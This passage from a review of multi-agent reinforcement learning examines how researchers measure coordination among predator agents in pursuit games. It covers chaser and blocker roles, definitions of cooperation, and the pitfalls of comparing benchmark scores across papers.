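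The predators all follow the same prey, so one's position helps to predict another's even if they ignore each other. To control for this, the researchers replaced one predator's behavior at test time with the motion of a double pendulum, which swings erratically and does not pursue the prey. If the other predators' movements reflected the pendulum's motion, those predators were probably reacting to it.

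Barton and colleagues recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of team. The pendulum strongly influenced the Spring predators and had no detectable influence on the Chasers, so the measure was correct in the two cases where the researchers knew the answer. The trained predators earned by far the most reward but were barely distinguishable from the Chasers on this measure. The researchers thought the trained predators' influence on each other might be slightly above zero, but too weak to support a conclusion.

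This is good evidence that reward and influence don't always go together, but weaker evidence that the trained predators did not coordinate. They had never trained with a teammate that moved like a pendulum and may have had no useful response to one. Predators can also coordinate by watching the prey, as Yong and Miikkulainen's blockers did, and such predators have little reason to react to a teammate that isn't chasing it. The trained predators had practised only 25-step episodes, so nearly all of each test went beyond what they had learned to handle. The ten episodes also appear to come from one trained team of each kind, so another training run might have given a different result.

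*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes using the same measure in training, so that agents learn from both the game's reward and their influence on each other. This may be risky, because the Spring predators influenced each other strongly but still earned much less than the trained team.

### Chasers, blockers and human prey

Biologists have seen hunters take different roles, with some chasing prey and others blocking its escape, in only a few vertebrates, including lions and chimpanzees. They have often assumed that this requires a large brain and some understanding of the other hunters' intentions. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui et al., 2024, eLife) tested whether simple learners could learn to take different roles too.

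They removed the obstacles from simple tag and trained every agent with its own deep Q-network. No predator shared a network with its teammates or had a built-in model of them. An episode lasted up to 30 seconds, or 300 steps. A predator earned 1 for a capture and lost 1 for leaving the square arena. The researchers varied three things:

- the number of predators (one, two or three);
- the predators' acceleration (120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's);
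- whether a capture rewarded every predator or only the captor.

A lone predator has nobody to share with, so this makes 15 conditions.

Predators that matched or exceeded the prey's acceleration did not need help, since a lone one succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes, so the researchers analysed only the slow predators. A lone slow predator rarely succeeded, and each extra predator raised the success rate.

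To test whether teams did better than lone hunters would, the researchers compared each team's success rate with that of the same number of independent hunters. If a lone predator succeeds with probability p, then n independent ones succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, two would succeed 19 per cent of the time and three 27 per cent. The slow teams did much better than this formula predicts, except for pairs in which only the captor earned a reward. The predators in the other slow teams therefore helped each other, though they might have done so without reacting to each other, because a prey that runs from one chaser can run into another.

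The evidence for separate roles comes from maps of where each agent spent its time. A chaser's map should resemble the prey's, and a blocker's should not. These are the correlations between each slow predator's map and the prey's:

| Team | Reward to the captor only | Reward to all |
|---|---|---|
| One predator | 0.95 | Not applicable |
| Two predators | 0.83 and 0.78 | 0.65 and 0.01 |
| Three predators | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

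With a shared reward, one member of the pair chased while the other stayed in a small area and waited. But dividing the roles did not always raise the score. Teams of three caught the prey about equally often with shared and individual rewards, partly because predators with individual rewards sometimes also blocked the prey, using the arena's edges and their teammates' chases.

Tsutsui et al. then examined the networks' internal activity. With a shared reward, this activity varied clearly with each predator's distance from the prey. The input did not include the teammate's distance to the prey, so the networks must have learned to compute it from the positions. The researchers also hand-coded a pair of predators that behaved similarly. Each predator checks which of the two is closer to the prey, and the closer one chases it. The other approaches, takes a shortcut or goes to a waiting point,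 depending on which predator it is and on a distance threshold of 0.4, a fifth of the arena's width.

The hand-written pair shows that a few rules are enough to produce these roles, but the networks may not follow the same rules. Calling the rules "distance-based" is slightly incomplete, because they also check for the edge of the arena and whether the prey is circling clockwise, and their waiting points come from where the trained predators had waited.

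Finally, ten men aged 22 to 25 steered the prey with a joystick, in 50 episodes against each of the five slow teams. With each added predator, success again rose and the chases got shorter. The networks' activity differed clearly from their activity against the learned prey, so the predators were coping with unfamiliar situations. A lone predator sometimes stayed in one place, which the teams rarely did.

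This test is more convincing than a score against a training partner, but the humans were easier to catch than the learned prey. An episode also counted as a successful hunt if the prey left the arena, so some successes may be steering errors. The ten "random seeds" behind the simulated results are ten sets of starting positions, not ten training runs, so the narrow error bars give little indication of how often training would produce a blocker.

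### What a pair gains from hunting together

Some researchers test for coordination by withholding information from the agents. *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (2020) includes a control in which predators can't see their teammates, and says this removes their ability to coordinate. That claim is too strong, because Yong and Miikkulainen's predators coordinated without seeing each other.

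Atif and colleagues measured the gain from teamwork more directly in their comparison of central and independent Q-learning. Let c be the number of captures per step, A and B the trained predators, and R a predator that moves at random:

gain = c(A, B) − c(A, R) − c(R, B) + c(R, R)

Suppose two random predators make 2 captures in 100 steps, and pairing either predator A or predator B with a random one raises the total to 5. A and B each add 3 captures, so together they should make 8 if they hunt independently. If they make 10, they gain 2 from hunting together. To count as coordinated, a pair had to show such a gain and also catch prey together, or flank it, more often than random predators facing the same trained prey.

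Few pairs met this standard. On the small grid, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 settings, but they flanked it less often in 21, because they usually came from the same side. They gained from hunting together in only two settings, and the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the predators' occasional random moves. On the larger grid, none of the pairs coordinated. A count of joint captures alone would have suggested teamwork on the small grid, but two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern.

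Another common measure, how well one agent's move predicts its partner's in the same situation, was also misleading. It rose in all 12 combinations of method and setting when predators broke ties by taking the first action on the list, but this shared rule did not help them as a team.

Before measuring coordination, the researchers wrote down their prediction that slower predators would coordinate more, in line with earlier work on collaborative hunting. Instead, predators caught prey together least often when the prey was faster. The task may explain the disagreement with Tsutsui et al., since a single predator on these grids could catch even the faster prey, while a lone slow predator in the eLife study rarely could. Tsutsui et al. also did not examine the roles within their faster teams, so they have not shown that such teams never divide the work.

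### When a simple rule counts as cooperation

Korf found that predators following simple rules could catch the prey, and concluded that they did not need explicit cooperation. Tsutsui et al. found that simple rules could also produce a chaser and a blocker, and concluded that cooperation does not need sophisticated thinking. The two papers draw on similar evidence but use "cooperation" differently. For Korf, it meant messages, leaders or plans. Tsutsui et al. use definitions from biology, in which cooperation means that two or more individuals hunt together, and collaboration means that they also take complementary roles.

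Neither biological definition refers to the hunter's internal processes. A blocker that sets its position from two distances still closes the escape route, and the chaser still needs it there. It would be odd to stop calling this cooperation after learning how the blocker works, since any mechanism can look simple once explained.

The cost of a wide definition is that it rules out less. The table applies four definitions to three imaginary teams:

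| Definition | Chaser plus a blocker that always waits in one spot | Two chasers that ignore each other | Two chasers tied by springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hunt together and catch the prey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They take complementary roles | Yes | No | No |
| Each one's movements affect the other's | No | No | Yes |
| They catch more together than their separate contributions predict | Probably | Depends on the prey | Depends on the prey |

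The choice of definition matters when, for example, a second blocker replaces the chaser. Both predators may then wait forever, even though the original team had complementary roles. Predators that respond to each other might notice that nobody is chasing, so a designer of robots that must work with replacements needs evidence of mutual response. A biologist who wants to know whether fish could evolve divided roles can use the wider definition. The eLife study is relevant evidence under that definition, though its editor's evaluation describes the setting as "a highly idealized open environment".

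### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Even the simplest claim, that one team catches prey better than another, is hard to check across papers, because games with the same name differ in their rules and in how performance is measured.

*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the number of steps to capture, which depends on how a paper counts failures. Suppose one team catches the prey in 10 steps half the time and never catches it otherwise, with a limit of 100 steps. Its average is 55 if failures count as 100 steps and 10 if they are left out. A team that always needs 55 steps would look equally good by the first method and far worse by the second. Barrett and colleagues avoided this problem by counting captures in a fixed time.

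*Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the share of successful episodes and the reward of one of the prey, and treats a lower reward as a sign of better predators. But that prey was learning too, so a low reward could also mean that it had learned badly.

Returns are the hardest to interpret. *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism* (2023) reports a reward 17.2 per cent better than that of MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. The game has seven predators and three faster prey, and the reward is minus the predators' distances to the nearest prey, with penalties for collisions. The percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. For example, an improvement from −100 to −82.8 is 17.2 per cent, but if every episode's reward were 50 higher, the same behavior would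 give an improvement from −50 to −32.8, or 34 per cent. The percentage also doesn't measure how many prey the team caught.

Sometimes even the scale of the scores is unclear. Barton and colleagues report mean rewards of 1.85 for Chasers and 13.70 for trained predators, label them as log-scaled, and describe the gap as roughly an order of magnitude. That description fits if the numbers are plain averages, but if they are natural logarithms, the gap would be a factor of over 100,000.

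With few training runs, one method can look much better than another by chance. On tasks like the catch grid, a run tends to succeed or fail outright. If each run of two methods has a 50 per cent chance of success and each method is run three times, one will beat the other by at least two successes in 22 per cent of comparisons. With ten runs each, a gap of at least two-thirds of the runs, which means seven successes, would appear in about one in 400 comparisons.

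A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and one for its rival gives the new method 20 chances at a lucky score. If the scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will be about 9 points above average. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage, but it does not help a rival whose only setting was poor.

**No simple baseline.** Without a comparison to a hand-written rule, a score that plain chasing would also have reached can be mistaken for learned teamwork. *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) includes this comparison. It reports that its method, which extends DDPG with a central critic, earned more reward than both rule-based and learned methods on all the tasks tested, including predator-prey.

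Kölle and colleagues included two baselines in their simulated sea, one that moves at random and one that heads for the closest prey. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022) uses a somewhat stronger rule, replacing trained pursuers with "Interceptors" that head for the nearest point where they could meet the evader, given its current speed and heading. Interceptors ignore their teammates, but unlike pursuers that head for the closest prey, they get in front of prey that runs in a straight line. If a trained team can't beat the Interceptors, its score isn't evidence that it needs teamwork.

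### What evaluation studies have found

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by agents choosing incompatible actions, rather than by one agent's inability to act well alone. A low total reward can't distinguish the two. Their method looks for situations in which agents that share a reward expect very different returns, such as 100 and 20, and tests the team there. In most set-ups, this found more low-scoring episodes than random or evolutionary search did. In a pursuit game with limited sight, however, such a gap may be reasonable, because a predator that can see the prey should expect a higher return than one that can't.

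Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, compared nine learning methods on a game in which agents choose tasks and travel to them. If several agents pick the same task, only the closest keeps it and the others lose a turn, much like predators heading for the same square beside the prey. In 121 of 276 comparisons, two methods' returns were within 1 per cent of each other, but in 38 of those 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's. This shows that nearly equal returns can come from different behavior, though the difference may be small if lost turns are rare.

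They also trained three of the methods with a penalty for agents picking the same task. Clashes fell by 22.4 per cent for one method, 11.7 per cent for QMIX and 3.8 per cent for independent Q-learning, while the return changed by less than 0.4 per cent for each. Clashes evidently had little effect on the return in that game, so the return is a poor measure of how well agents avoid them. Fewer clashes also don't always mean better performance. In a simulated warehouse, MAPPO's robots almost never got in each other's way but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7 for independent PPO.

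A benchmark may also fail to require the skill it was built to test. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) compared agents trained with and without memory on 37 tasks in which agents see only part of the situation or must coordinate. Memory helped reliably in only 16 of them, partly because the learning methods did not always make use of it. In Hanabi, a card game built around hidden information, memory brought no significant gain for this reason. The study did not include a pursuit game, but the same check is easy to run there. If predators without memory do as well as predators with it, the game's difficulty does not come from having to remember where the prey went.

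Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next move, and found such a link in 30 of the 37 tasks. They counted a link if the measure exceeded its average on shuffled data for any agent in any of up to four training set-ups. Noise alone would exceed that average about half the time, so with four independent set-ups it would produce at least one apparent link 94 per cent of the time. The seven tasks without a link are therefore more informative than the 30 with one.

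Easy tasks cause a different problem, because scores can't separate methods that all come close to the maximum. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 29 papers from 2022 and found that the easier StarCraft maps had become trivial. Some maps could be solved by memorising a sequence of actions, because the battles always unfolded in the same way. The review also cites evidence that researchers had overfitted their methods to the StarCraft challenge and to the particle environment, the family that includes simple tag. Reported results for QMIX on the same maps still varied widely from paper to paper.

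Researchers have since moved to harder tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) adds games with rare rewards and with images as input. It excludes games with scripted opponents, including pursuit games in which the prey flees by a fixed rule.

The 2023 review updates *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022), which covered 75 papers, a third of which gave no measure of uncertainty. Results for QMIX on one StarCraft map differed between papers even when the game version, training time and other reported details were the same. Gorsane and colleagues also reanalysed published data in which QMIX clearly beat VDN across 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

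Their recommended standard includes:

- ten training runs per method, with the same tuning budget for every method;
- 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, and 320 for the best policy found in training;
- the return together with a measure specific to the game, such as the win rate;
- 95 per cent confidence intervals, and averages across tasks that leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs;
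- more than one environment, with a fixed set of tasks that the environment's designers choose.

For a pursuit game, the game-specific measure would be captures. The standard addresses luck, tuning and selective reporting, but as Atif and colleagues point out, it compares learning methods only with each other. A paper could follow every step and still not show that a predator running straight at the prey would have scored just as well.
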